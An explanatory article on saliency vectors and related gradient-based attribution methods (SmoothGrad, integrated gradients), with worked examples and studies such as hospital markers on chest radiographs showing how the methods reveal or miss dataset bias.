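# Saliency vectors and their use in detecting dataset bias

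## What is a saliency vector, and what is dataset bias?

A saliency vector is a list of numbers that shows how strongly one output of a trained machine-learning model responds to a small change in each part of its input. The list has an entry for every pixel if the model classifies photographs, or for every measurement if it works from blood tests. Researchers compute it as the gradient of the output with respect to the input. One use of saliency vectors is looking for dataset bias, in which the way people collected or labelled the training data links the right answer to something irrelevant.

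Hospital markers on chest radiographs illustrate how saliency vectors relate to dataset bias. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient, at the edge of the field of view, to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network that could identify the hospital from the token could therefore make a fair guess at the diagnosis without using any information from the lungs.

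### From pixels to class scores

A classifier is a function that takes a set of input features and returns a score for each class, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". An input feature is a single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel, a laboratory value, or one component of a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside a language model). Zech and colleagues shrank every radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 50,176 input features, one brightness value per pixel.

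Between the pixels and the scores lie the layers of the network. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written θ. The raw score that comes out for class c is the logit, f_c(x), which can be any real number. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

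p_c(x) = exp f_c(x) / Σ_k exp f_k(x)

If the logit for pneumonia is 2 and the logit for no pneumonia is 0, the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Logits of 7 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The partial derivative ∂f_c/∂x_i is the rate at which the logit changes as input feature i changes and all the others stay put. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the partial derivative of the pneumonia logit at one corner pixel is 3. Brightening that pixel by 0.01 then raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient collects these rates for all d input features, and this is the saliency vector, also called the input gradient:

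s(x) = ∇ₓ f_c(x) = (∂f_c/∂x_1, …, ∂f_c/∂x_d)

It belongs to one model, one class and one input. In general a different radiograph gives a different vector, even from the same network. The exception is a linear classifier, f_c(x) = w·x + b, whose saliency vector is the weight vector w for every image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from that case. In a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

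f_c(x) ≈ f_c(x₀) + s(x₀)·(x − x₀)

The approximation is good for small changes. Erasing the whole metal token is a large one, and there it may fail badly.

Training uses a different gradient, which is easy to confuse with the saliency vector. A training procedure measures the error between the classifier's output and the correct label as a single number, the loss L, and computes ∇_θ L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. It then moves the parameters a small step against that gradient, and repeats this over many images. To get a saliency vector, one differentiates with respect to the pixels instead and updates nothing. Both calculations use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, so any software that can train a network can also produce its saliency vectors, with one backward pass per image. The two gradients also differ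 in length. The network of Zech and colleagues had 6,963,081 parameters, while each input image had 50,176 pixels.

In the bias literature, "gradient" may mean a gradient with respect to the input or one with respect to the model's parameters. For example, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions a method called PGD, which uses the size of each training example's gradient to identify the examples that run against a bias. That gradient is taken with respect to the parameters, and it does not locate anything in the image.

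### Saliency maps and where they came from

A saliency map displays the entries of the vector as brightness at the positions of their pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of each entry or, for colour images, the largest absolute value across each pixel's colour channels. On a radiograph, a bright patch over the token would mean that the pneumonia logit is sensitive to those pixels.

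People also use "saliency map" for pictures made from variants of the gradient. The wider family is called attribution methods, which score each input feature for its part in a model's output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists half a dozen other names for the same thing and sorts the methods in two ways. The first is by whether they alter parts of the input and record what happens to the output, or use differentiation. The second is by whether they need a baseline, a reference input such as a black image to compare with the actual one. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which usually stops at the last convolutional layer, do not. All of these methods should be faithful, meaning that their scores should match what actually drives the output, but the chapter points out that there is ordinarily no correct explanation to check a map against.

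In the study of human vision, the same term has an unrelated meaning. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to a model that Koch and Ullman proposed in 1985, in which a saliency map encodes how conspicuous each place in a scene is. Their example is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. The map is computed from contrasts in colour, intensity and orientation to model where attention goes, and it doesn't involve a classifier. A shiny token may catch a radiologist's eye without affecting a network's logit, or affect the logit without catching the radiologist's eye.

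Differentiating a model by its inputs is older than deep learning. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, trace the "partial derivatives method" of sensitivity analysis to work in the 1990s by Zurada, Dimopoulos, Engelbrecht and others, who evaluated the derivatives over a whole dataset, in part to find input variables that could be removed from a network. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, drew maps over brain scans, but they defined saliency as the change in the training cost when an input is removed, not as the gradient. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, turned to single cases. Their "explanation vector" is the gradient of a class probability at one data point, and they tried it on flowers, handwritten digits and molecules. Simonyan and colleagues,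 who credit that work, applied the technique to a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They differentiated the logit instead of the probability because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

### Spurious features, dataset bias and reliance

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. "Feature" has a broader meaning here than in "input feature", since a metal token covers many pixels. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spuriousness relative to the task: once someone has decided which features are relevant, any correlation between the label and another feature is spurious, however strong. The token is spurious for diagnosing pneumonia but relevant for identifying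 which hospital took the image. Deciding whether a feature is spurious therefore requires a person who knows the task, because statistics on the data cannot determine which features are relevant.

Dataset bias ties the spurious feature to the label. Zech and colleagues suspect that both collection and labelling caused it in their data. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Pooling these images with the NIH's then linked the features peculiar to Mount Sinai's radiographs to the pneumonia label.

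The survey distinguishes correlations that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, from those already present in the world, such as waterbirds living near water. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) counts the second kind as dataset bias too. For example, if nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a grass detector does well at finding cows. Collecting more photographs in the same way doesn't remove this bias, because nearly all the new cows will also be on grass.

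An older, related use of "dataset bias" involves no task label. In 2011 Torralba and Efros asked whether a classifier could name the dataset that an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the experiment with three large and supposedly more diverse collections, and the network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with one third for guessing. Cues to an image's origin are only harmful when origin is correlated with the label, as it is in the radiographs. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It didn't need the token to do this. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% probability. The tag in the corner is therefore a simplified example of a cue that can be much more diffuse,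 such as differences in image processing or compression that aren't confined to one spot.

Demographic bias is one of these cases. If a model is trained on past hiring decisions that favoured men, signs of gender in a résumé predict the label much as the token predicts pneumonia. The survey finds little technical difference between the two, though the reasons for objecting to them differ. Some demographic failures have a different cause. Geirhos and colleagues mention face recognition systems with higher error rates for minority groups, which could result from too few training images of those groups, without any spurious feature.

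A model may not use a correlation that exists in its training data. Reliance is the model's use of a feature, and experimenters can test for it by adding or removing the feature and checking whether the predictions change. For example, they can paint out the metal token, or paste it onto a clean image, and see whether the pneumonia score moves. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) gives a reason to expect reliance. Training only minimises error, so a network picks up any feature that lowers the error, and it tends to prefer a simple feature to a more informative one that is harder to learn. The well-known heat maps in which the token is highlighted came from the network that Zech and colleagues had trained to name the hospital. They show that the token identifies the hospital, but not how much the pneumonia network used it. Experimenters who want to know the right answer beforehand insert the spurious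 feature into the training data themselves, and this is called a planted bias.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. If those images are chosen at random, they come from the same hospitals as the training images, with the same tokens and the same rates of disease, so relying on the token improves the classifier's accuracy on them just as it did in training.

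A test set might contain 1,000 radiographs, 500 with a tag and 500 without. Pneumonia appears in 475 of the tagged images and 25 of the untagged ones. A classifier that predicts pneumonia from the tag alone is right on 950 images, an accuracy of 95%. But it misses pneumonia in all 25 untagged images that show it, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero.

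Geirhos and colleagues trained a toy network to sort stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with that layout but no better than chance once the positions changed. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would all fit the original data, so testing on data from that source can't distinguish between them.

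Zech and colleagues measured the effect on real radiographs using the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on images from the NIH alone, and 0.815 on images from an outside source in Indiana. Ranking the combined images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861, so much of the network's 0.931 could come from telling the hospitals apart.

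The drop in Indiana is weaker evidence than it looks, since that set had only 39 pneumonia cases and its patients differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment. They drew five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from either hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
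|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on data from the hospitals it was trained on. Its Indiana scores were lower with every unbalanced cohort than with the balanced one. When the hospitals had equal rates of the diagnosis, the gap between the two sets of scores nearly disappeared.

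Testing on outside data will not catch every bias either. Chest tubes treat a collapsed lung, so they often appear in radiographs with that label, probably at most hospitals. A network that detects the tube could pass an external test and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived and has no tube yet. Worst-group accuracy would expose this failure, but only if someone had thought to group the images by whether they show a chest tube. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) raises the same objection to methods for correcting bias, which typically assume that the spurious attribute is already known. Computing a saliency vector doesn't require suspecting a particular attribute beforehand, because the vector includes a number for every pixel.

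## What does a saliency vector say about a single prediction?

To compute a saliency vector for one radiograph, the software first runs a forward pass, feeding the image through the network and storing the value of every unit. The user then chooses which output to differentiate, such as the pneumonia logit. The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at that output and 0 at all the others. At each layer, it multiplies the incoming derivatives by the layer's own derivatives. The final derivatives, taken with respect to the pixels, make up the saliency vector.

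The backward pass needs the stored values because of the non-linear functions between layers. The most common one in image networks is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. In the backward pass, a unit lets the derivative through only if its value before the ReLU was positive. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example with four units whose values before the ReLU are 1, 0, −1 and −10. If the derivatives 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1 arrive from the layer above, only the 0.4 passes through.

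The saliency vector differs from one radiograph to the next because the image determines which units block the derivative. In a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs, the logit is exactly linear in the pixels as long as no unit switches on or off. Within that range, the saliency vector predicts changes in the logit without error. The slope changes once a unit switches, and the vector does not describe the new slope.

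### The cost of a backward pass

A more direct way to find out what a classifier responds to is to change the image and run the classifier again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. Doing this one pixel at a time on a radiograph of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,176 forward passes, plus one for the original. Covering squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the 50,176 to 196, but gives only one score per square. A backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation of a forward pass, however many pixels there are.

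Weather forecasters have long used adjoint models, which trace the sensitivity of one forecast quantity back to all the initial conditions in a single run. A saliency vector is the machine-learning counterpart of an adjoint model's output, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*.

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, measured the time saved and accuracy lost by using the gradient to estimate the effects of mutations. Their network takes a DNA sequence and predicts how accessible it is in 81 cell types. Biologists often probe such a model by swapping each letter of the sequence for each of the three others, which takes 3L forward passes for a sequence of L letters. The gradient estimates the effects of all these swaps at once. Each position has four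 input features, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. The estimated effect of a swap is therefore the derivative for the new letter minus the derivative for the old one.

For a thousand sequences of 1,000 letters, the full set of swaps took 2,383 seconds and the gradient took 11. At 20,000 letters, the gradient was about 8,000 times faster. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.7 with the true changes. The correlation peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the data and had fallen to 0.71 by the time the network made its best predictions. Sasse and colleagues suspect that the network learned roughly linear relationships first and non-linear ones, which a gradient can't capture, later. If so, a saliency vector can predict the effect of real changes less accurately as the model improves. The loss is modest compared with the difference between two separately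 trained copies of the network, whose true changes correlated at only 0.58.

### Sign, size and colour

A positive entry means that raising the feature slightly would raise the output, and a negative entry means that doing so would lower it. Each entry is measured in units of output per unit of its feature, so comparing the sizes of two entries assumes that one unit means something similar for both features. This assumption is reasonable for two pixels but not for a laboratory value and a tag.

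Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large absolute value as a sign that a small change to the pixel would greatly affect the class score. Their maps discard the sign, so they show where the classifier is sensitive but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the class score. For colour images, the map also depends on how the three channels are combined. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue at one pixel are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, which gives the pixel a score of 0.5. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) instead adds the absolute values, which would give 1.0. Adding the signed values would give 0.2, because red and green partly cancel, and the pixel would look dim on the map even though the classifier is quite sensitive to it.

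The network that Simonyan and colleagues used classified ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, so they computed a map for each version and averaged them. They then tested whether the maps showed where objects were. They sampled the object's colours from the brightest 5% of pixels and the background's from the dimmest 30%, and a segmentation program used these colours to extend the two regions across the image. They needed this step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. A box drawn around the resulting object region was wrong for 46.4% of test images, with five guesses allowed per image. The winner of that year's competition had an error of 29.9%, but it was trained on images with the objects' locations marked, while this network was trained only on class labels.

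The maps therefore contained information about location, but a map need not always highlight the object. If a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, an accurate map of its sensitivity would be bright on the grass.

### A bone finding and a hospital tag

A classifier with two input features makes it possible to check the gradient against the exact answer. Let x₁ be the strength of some finding in the bone, and let x₂ be 1 if a hospital's tag is present and 0 if not. The logit for "abnormal" is

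z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3

and the logit for "normal" is fixed at 0, so the softmax reduces to p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The saliency vector of the logit is (2, 4) for every image. For the probability, the chain rule adds a factor:

∂p/∂x_i = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂x_i

That factor is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the results for a weak finding without a tag and a strong finding with one. The last two columns cover adding the tag in the first case and removing it in the second.

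| (x₁, x₂) | Logit | Probability | Gradient of logit | Gradient of probability | Estimated change in p | Actual change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | (2, 4) | (0.21, 0.42) | +0.42 | +0.76 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0.953 | (2, 4) | (0.09, 0.18) | −0.18 | −0.68 |

Adding the tag to the untagged image raises the probability from 0.119 to 0.881, nearly twice the change that the gradient predicts. The slope rises from 0.42 at x₂ = 0 to 1 at x₂ = 0.5, then falls back to 0.42 at x₂ = 1, with an average of 0.76. At (1, 1), the gradient underestimates the tag's effect by almost a factor of four. A tag is either present or absent, so the small change that the gradient describes never happens in practice. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* makes the same point about genetic sequences, where a mutation replaces a whole letter.

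The largest entry in the saliency vector for the untagged image belongs to the tag, even though the image has no tag. The tag adds nothing to this patient's score, while the bone finding adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. A saliency vector measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a feature changed. This differs from how much the feature contributes to the current score.

Higgs and colleagues demonstrated the difference between sensitivity and contribution on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a standard toy model of chaotic weather. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead, and computed the true sensitivities from the equations. The network's saliency vectors were almost uncorrelated (between −0.08 and 0.02) with scores from methods that estimate each feature's contribution relative to a reference the method fixes. When they ignored the signs,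 the correlation rose to as much as 0.35, so maps of absolute values can make sensitivity and contribution look more alike than they are.

Their experiment also shows that a model's sensitivities can differ from those of the system it predicts. The network's forecasts were most accurate in the stable parts of the system, but its sensitivities matched the equations least well there. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so a network can forecast accurately even when its sensitivities are wrong. Saliency vectors reflect the model's own sensitivities, which is an advantage for detecting dataset bias because the aim is to find out what the model has learned, even where that differs from medicine or physics.

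In a deep network, the entry for an absent tag may be zero even when the network relies on tags. If a unit that detects the tag has a negative value before its ReLU on an untagged image, the ReLU's derivative is zero, and no gradient passes through that unit to the corner pixels. The linear logit in the example has no ReLU, so it is equally sensitive to the tag whether or not one is present.

### Logit or probability

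Doctors and other users of a classifier normally see probabilities, but most saliency maps are gradients of a logit. In a related experiment, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that scored highly for a chosen class, and found that maximizing the probability produced less distinct images than maximizing the logit.

With many classes, the chain rule for the softmax gives

∇p_c = p_c (∇f_c − Σ_k p_k ∇f_k)

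The expression in brackets is the gradient of the class's logit minus the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. When the network is almost certain of class c, that average nearly equals ∇f_c, so the difference almost disappears. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) isolates the factor p_c(1 − p_c) by which the softmax multiplies the gradient of the target logit. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples that combine several types of data, some of them missing, uses the predicted class's logit to avoid this shrinkage.

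In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) generally recommend using the gradient of the probability rather than the logit, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the logits for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" equally. The softmax depends only on their difference, so the pixel has no effect on the diagnosis, but its entry in the logit's saliency vector may be large. Two networks could even give identical probabilities for every image but have very different logit saliency maps.

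*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the question as still open. One of its objections to logits is that the map for a class can highlight regions that belong to other classes. For Grad-CAM, it proves that the probability map is a weighted sum of contrasts, each of them the map for the target class minus the map for one of its rivals. Rearranging the formula above gives the same result for the plain gradient:

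∇p_c = p_c Σ_(k≠c) p_k (∇f_c − ∇f_k)

With two classes, taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits avoids both problems. An equal shift in both logits cancels out, and no softmax shrinks the gradient. The single logit in the tag example is already such a difference, because the other logit is fixed at zero.

The probability gradient for two classes is this vector multiplied by p(1 − p), a single number for the whole image. In the example, the entry for the tag is therefore twice the entry for the finding under either choice. If the software scales each map to its own brightest pixel, the two maps will look identical. The choice matters when someone averages unscaled vectors over many images, because the probability gradient gives little weight to confident predictions. If a tag makes the classifier confident, the tagged images will count least in the average.

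### Flowers, digits and mutagenic compounds

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated probabilities. For problems with more than two classes, they used the probability that the case does not belong to its predicted class. This reverses the signs, so a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the predicted class less probable. For classifiers that don't output a differentiable probability, they fitted a smooth substitute to the classifier's decisions and took its gradient.

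An experiment on iris flowers shows why a separate vector for each case is useful. The classifier separated one species, *Iris versicolor*, from two others. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. The vectors for both species pointed towards *versicolor*, from opposite sides. Averaging the vectors over the two species could hide the importance of petal size, because the petal-size entries would partly cancel.

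On handwritten digits, the vectors for a "2" highlighted the places where extra strokes would turn it into an "8". Those pixels were blank, so the classifier was again sensitive to something absent from the image. One of the images labelled "2" was actually a dash that had been included in the dataset by mistake. Its vector showed which strokes would have to be added or removed to change the classifier's prediction, but did not show that the label was wrong.

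The largest experiment concerned mutagenicity, a chemical's ability to cause mutations in DNA, which drug developers need to rule out. Baehrens and colleagues had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by 142 input features, which were counts of particular molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model that gives smooth probabilities, on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on the remaining 4,512, and they computed an explanation vector for each of those compounds.

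Chemists already knew that some of the substructures cause mutations and that others make a harmful compound safer. The training data did not include this knowledge, so Baehrens and colleagues could use it to check the gradients. Nine of the ten known toxic substructures had positive gradients across the test compounds. When all 142 features were ranked from highest to lowest average gradient, these nine had a mean rank of 19. The five known detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, close to the 140 they would have had if they had filled the bottom five places. The results held for ten further random divisions of the data.

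Steroids were an exception that the averages did not show. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, generally makes a compound mutagenic, and the gradient for epoxides was positive in almost all the non-steroids that had one. In almost all the steroids with an epoxide, it was slightly below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to epoxides, and the classifier had learned this from the data. The vectors also suggested a weaker exception for steroids containing another toxic substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine, which Baehrens and colleagues had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature. This second exception is a hypothesis for chemists to test, since the gradients could reflect which steroids happened to be in the collection rather than a real chemical effect.

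The toxic substructure that failed the check was aromatic nitrosamine. It ranked 81st and had little effect on the classifier's predictions. Very few compounds in the collection contained it, and the random division left too few of them in the training set for the classifier to learn from. The gradient revealed this gap in the dataset only because chemists already knew the substructure was toxic. A harmless substructure would also have had a gradient near zero, and only a count of the compounds could show which explanation was right.

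This is good evidence that gradients can recover what a model has learned, at least for a smooth model with 142 meaningful features. Unlike an epoxide, whose effects a chemist can look up, a single pixel has no fixed meaning, because the same position may show a rib in one radiograph and a metal token in another.

### Small gradients on important features

A feature can be decisive for a prediction and still have a gradient close to zero. This happens when the output has saturated, meaning that it has levelled off and small changes in the feature barely affect it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give an example where the output changes by 0.993 in total but the local gradient is only 0.034. The function 1 − e^(−5x) behaves like this between x = 0 and x = 1. It rises steeply at first and is nearly flat at x = 1.

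Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took thirty random photographs and brightened each one in steps from black to its normal appearance. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most it did so by a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the values in the layers below them also levelled off. Using the logit instead of the probability therefore removes only the saturation caused by the softmax.

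They also examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the map had highlighted areas that were not necessary for the prediction. When a prediction is this confident, the gradients are tiny everywhere, and scaling the map for display makes the largest of them look important. The researchers therefore averaged the gradients over a series of darkened versions of the image, which is the idea behind integrated gradients.

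Saturation makes dataset bias especially hard to find when several cues are redundant. The chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. Suppose one input signals a hospital's token, the other signals its style of image processing, and both are fully present. The inputs then sum to 2, so the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Removing either cue alone leaves the output at 1, so covering parts of the image one at a time would also miss the bias. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Such redundancy is plausible in the radiographs of Zech and colleagues, where most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

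Baehrens and colleagues identified a related limit in their own method. They drew three clusters of points side by side, with the middle cluster in a different class from the outer two. Only horizontal position affects the classification. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at that cluster's centre, so the slope there is zero in every direction. The explanation vector at that point is therefore zero, although moving far enough left or right would change the class.

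The second derivatives can help here. The Hessian is the matrix of all of them, and near a peak x₀ it gives the approximation

p(x₀ + ε) ≈ p(x₀) + ½ εᵀHε

where ε is a small change in the input. The direction in which the probability curves most sharply is an eigenvector of H, and for the three clusters it is the horizontal direction. If the probability were 0.9·e^(−x₁²), for example, both first derivatives at the centre would be zero, but the second derivative would be −1.8 along x₁ and 0 along x₂. The Hessian identifies the feature that matters but can't supply a sign, since moving either way lowers the probability.

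The remedy is less practical for images, because a full Hessian for 50,176 pixels has about 2.5 billion entries. And the logit of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and any curvature in the probability comes from the softmax.

Where the probability is completely flat, the Hessian is also zero, so no derivative there is informative. Baehrens and colleagues suggest fitting a smoother substitute for the classifier, so that the slope at the class boundary extends into the flat region. Points close enough to a boundary then have a usable direction, but the vector is the gradient of the substitute and may not reflect how the classifier itself behaves.

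## Are integrated gradients and other variants better than the plain gradient?

The plain gradient has other problems besides saturation. Its maps of photographs look speckled, and its maps for two different classes in the same photograph can look almost identical. Researchers have proposed many variants, each meant to fix one or another of these problems. But the variants measure different quantities, so a variant that suits one question about a model may mislead on another.

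### Gradient times input

The simplest variant multiplies each entry of the saliency vector by the value of its feature:

GI_i(x) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to show how much each feature contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that feature. In a linear model, w_i x_i is exactly the amount that feature i adds to the score, and people regularly inspect these products when debugging linear models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point for deep networks.

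In the earlier example, the patient with a bone finding of 0.5 and no hospital tag has a logit of z = 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 = −2 and a saliency vector of (2, 4). Gradient times input gives (2 × 0.5, 4 × 0) = (1, 0). These scores correctly sum to 1, the difference between this patient's logit and the logit of −3 at (0, 0). With a tag, the patient's logit would have been 2, and the classifier would have labeled the radiograph abnormal. The tag's absence therefore determined the classification, but gradient times input gives the tag a score of zero because its value is zero.

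The same problem occurs in images when software codes black as 0, because multiplying by the input gives every black pixel a score of zero. Brocki and Chung (2020) demonstrated this in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*. They added a black square to a randomly chosen half of 4,000 photographs and trained a small network to detect the squares, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. They then drew maps with Rectified Gradients, a method that discards small values during the backward pass and multiplies the result by the input. Every score inside the squares was zero, although only the squares distinguished the two groups of photographs. When they removed the multiplication, the maps highlighted the squares.

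Rescaling the pixel values doesn't remove the blind spot. If they run from −0.5 to 0.5, it moves from black to mid-grey, and Brocki and Chung found that the maps then missed parts of grey owls. They also suggest that multiplying by the input explains why some maps hardly deteriorate when experimenters randomise a network's weights. The multiplication copies the photograph's edges into the map, which makes it look sharper without adding information about the model.

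### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is a remedy for speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved from one photograph to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from it, and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives changed considerably, even relative to the largest entry in the saliency vector. Their method therefore averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

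SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

SmoothGrad averages the slope around an image by adding noise to copies of it, using one backward pass per copy. A noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range generally worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. For the bone finding and the tag, SmoothGrad gives (2, 4) again, because the slope of a linear logit is the same everywhere.

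The evidence for SmoothGrad in that paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights lay on the object rather than the background. This is a poor criterion for finding dataset bias, because a correct map of a classifier that relies on the background would look incoherent. They also concede that the speckle might be accurate, because the network might depend on scattered pixels.

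### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method compares the input x with a baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, the software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points and computes a gradient at each one.

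"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" illustrates saturation with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that. The gradient at x = 2 is zero. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 would also give practically zero, because noise that small almost never moves x from 2 to below 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output.

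Integrated gradients also handles the earlier example of two redundant cues, the hospital's token and its image processing. Both gradients were zero because the network capped the cues' sum at 1, but integrated gradients from a baseline without the cues gives each a score of 0.5. It can therefore detect redundant spurious features that the plain gradient and covering one region at a time both miss.

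The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum and adding points to the path if it is off by more than about 5%. But a correct sum doesn't guarantee that the scores are useful. The table gives the scores for the patient at (0.5, 0), whose logit is −2.

| Method | Bone finding | Tag | Sum of scores | Logit minus baseline logit |
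|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or SmoothGrad | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | −4 | −3 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Average over both baselines | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |

With the untagged baseline, integrated gradients gives the tag a score of 0, as gradient times input does. With the tagged baseline, it gives the missing tag a score of −4, which shows that the tag's absence decided the case. Both sets of scores are correct, because they compare the patient with different reference cases. The −4 means that the patient's logit is 4 lower than it would be with a tag, so adding a tag would raise it.

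For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gets a model score near zero, usually a black image. In a radiograph without a token, the corner where the token would be may already be black. Those pixels then match the baseline, so integrated gradients gives the token's absence an attribution of zero.

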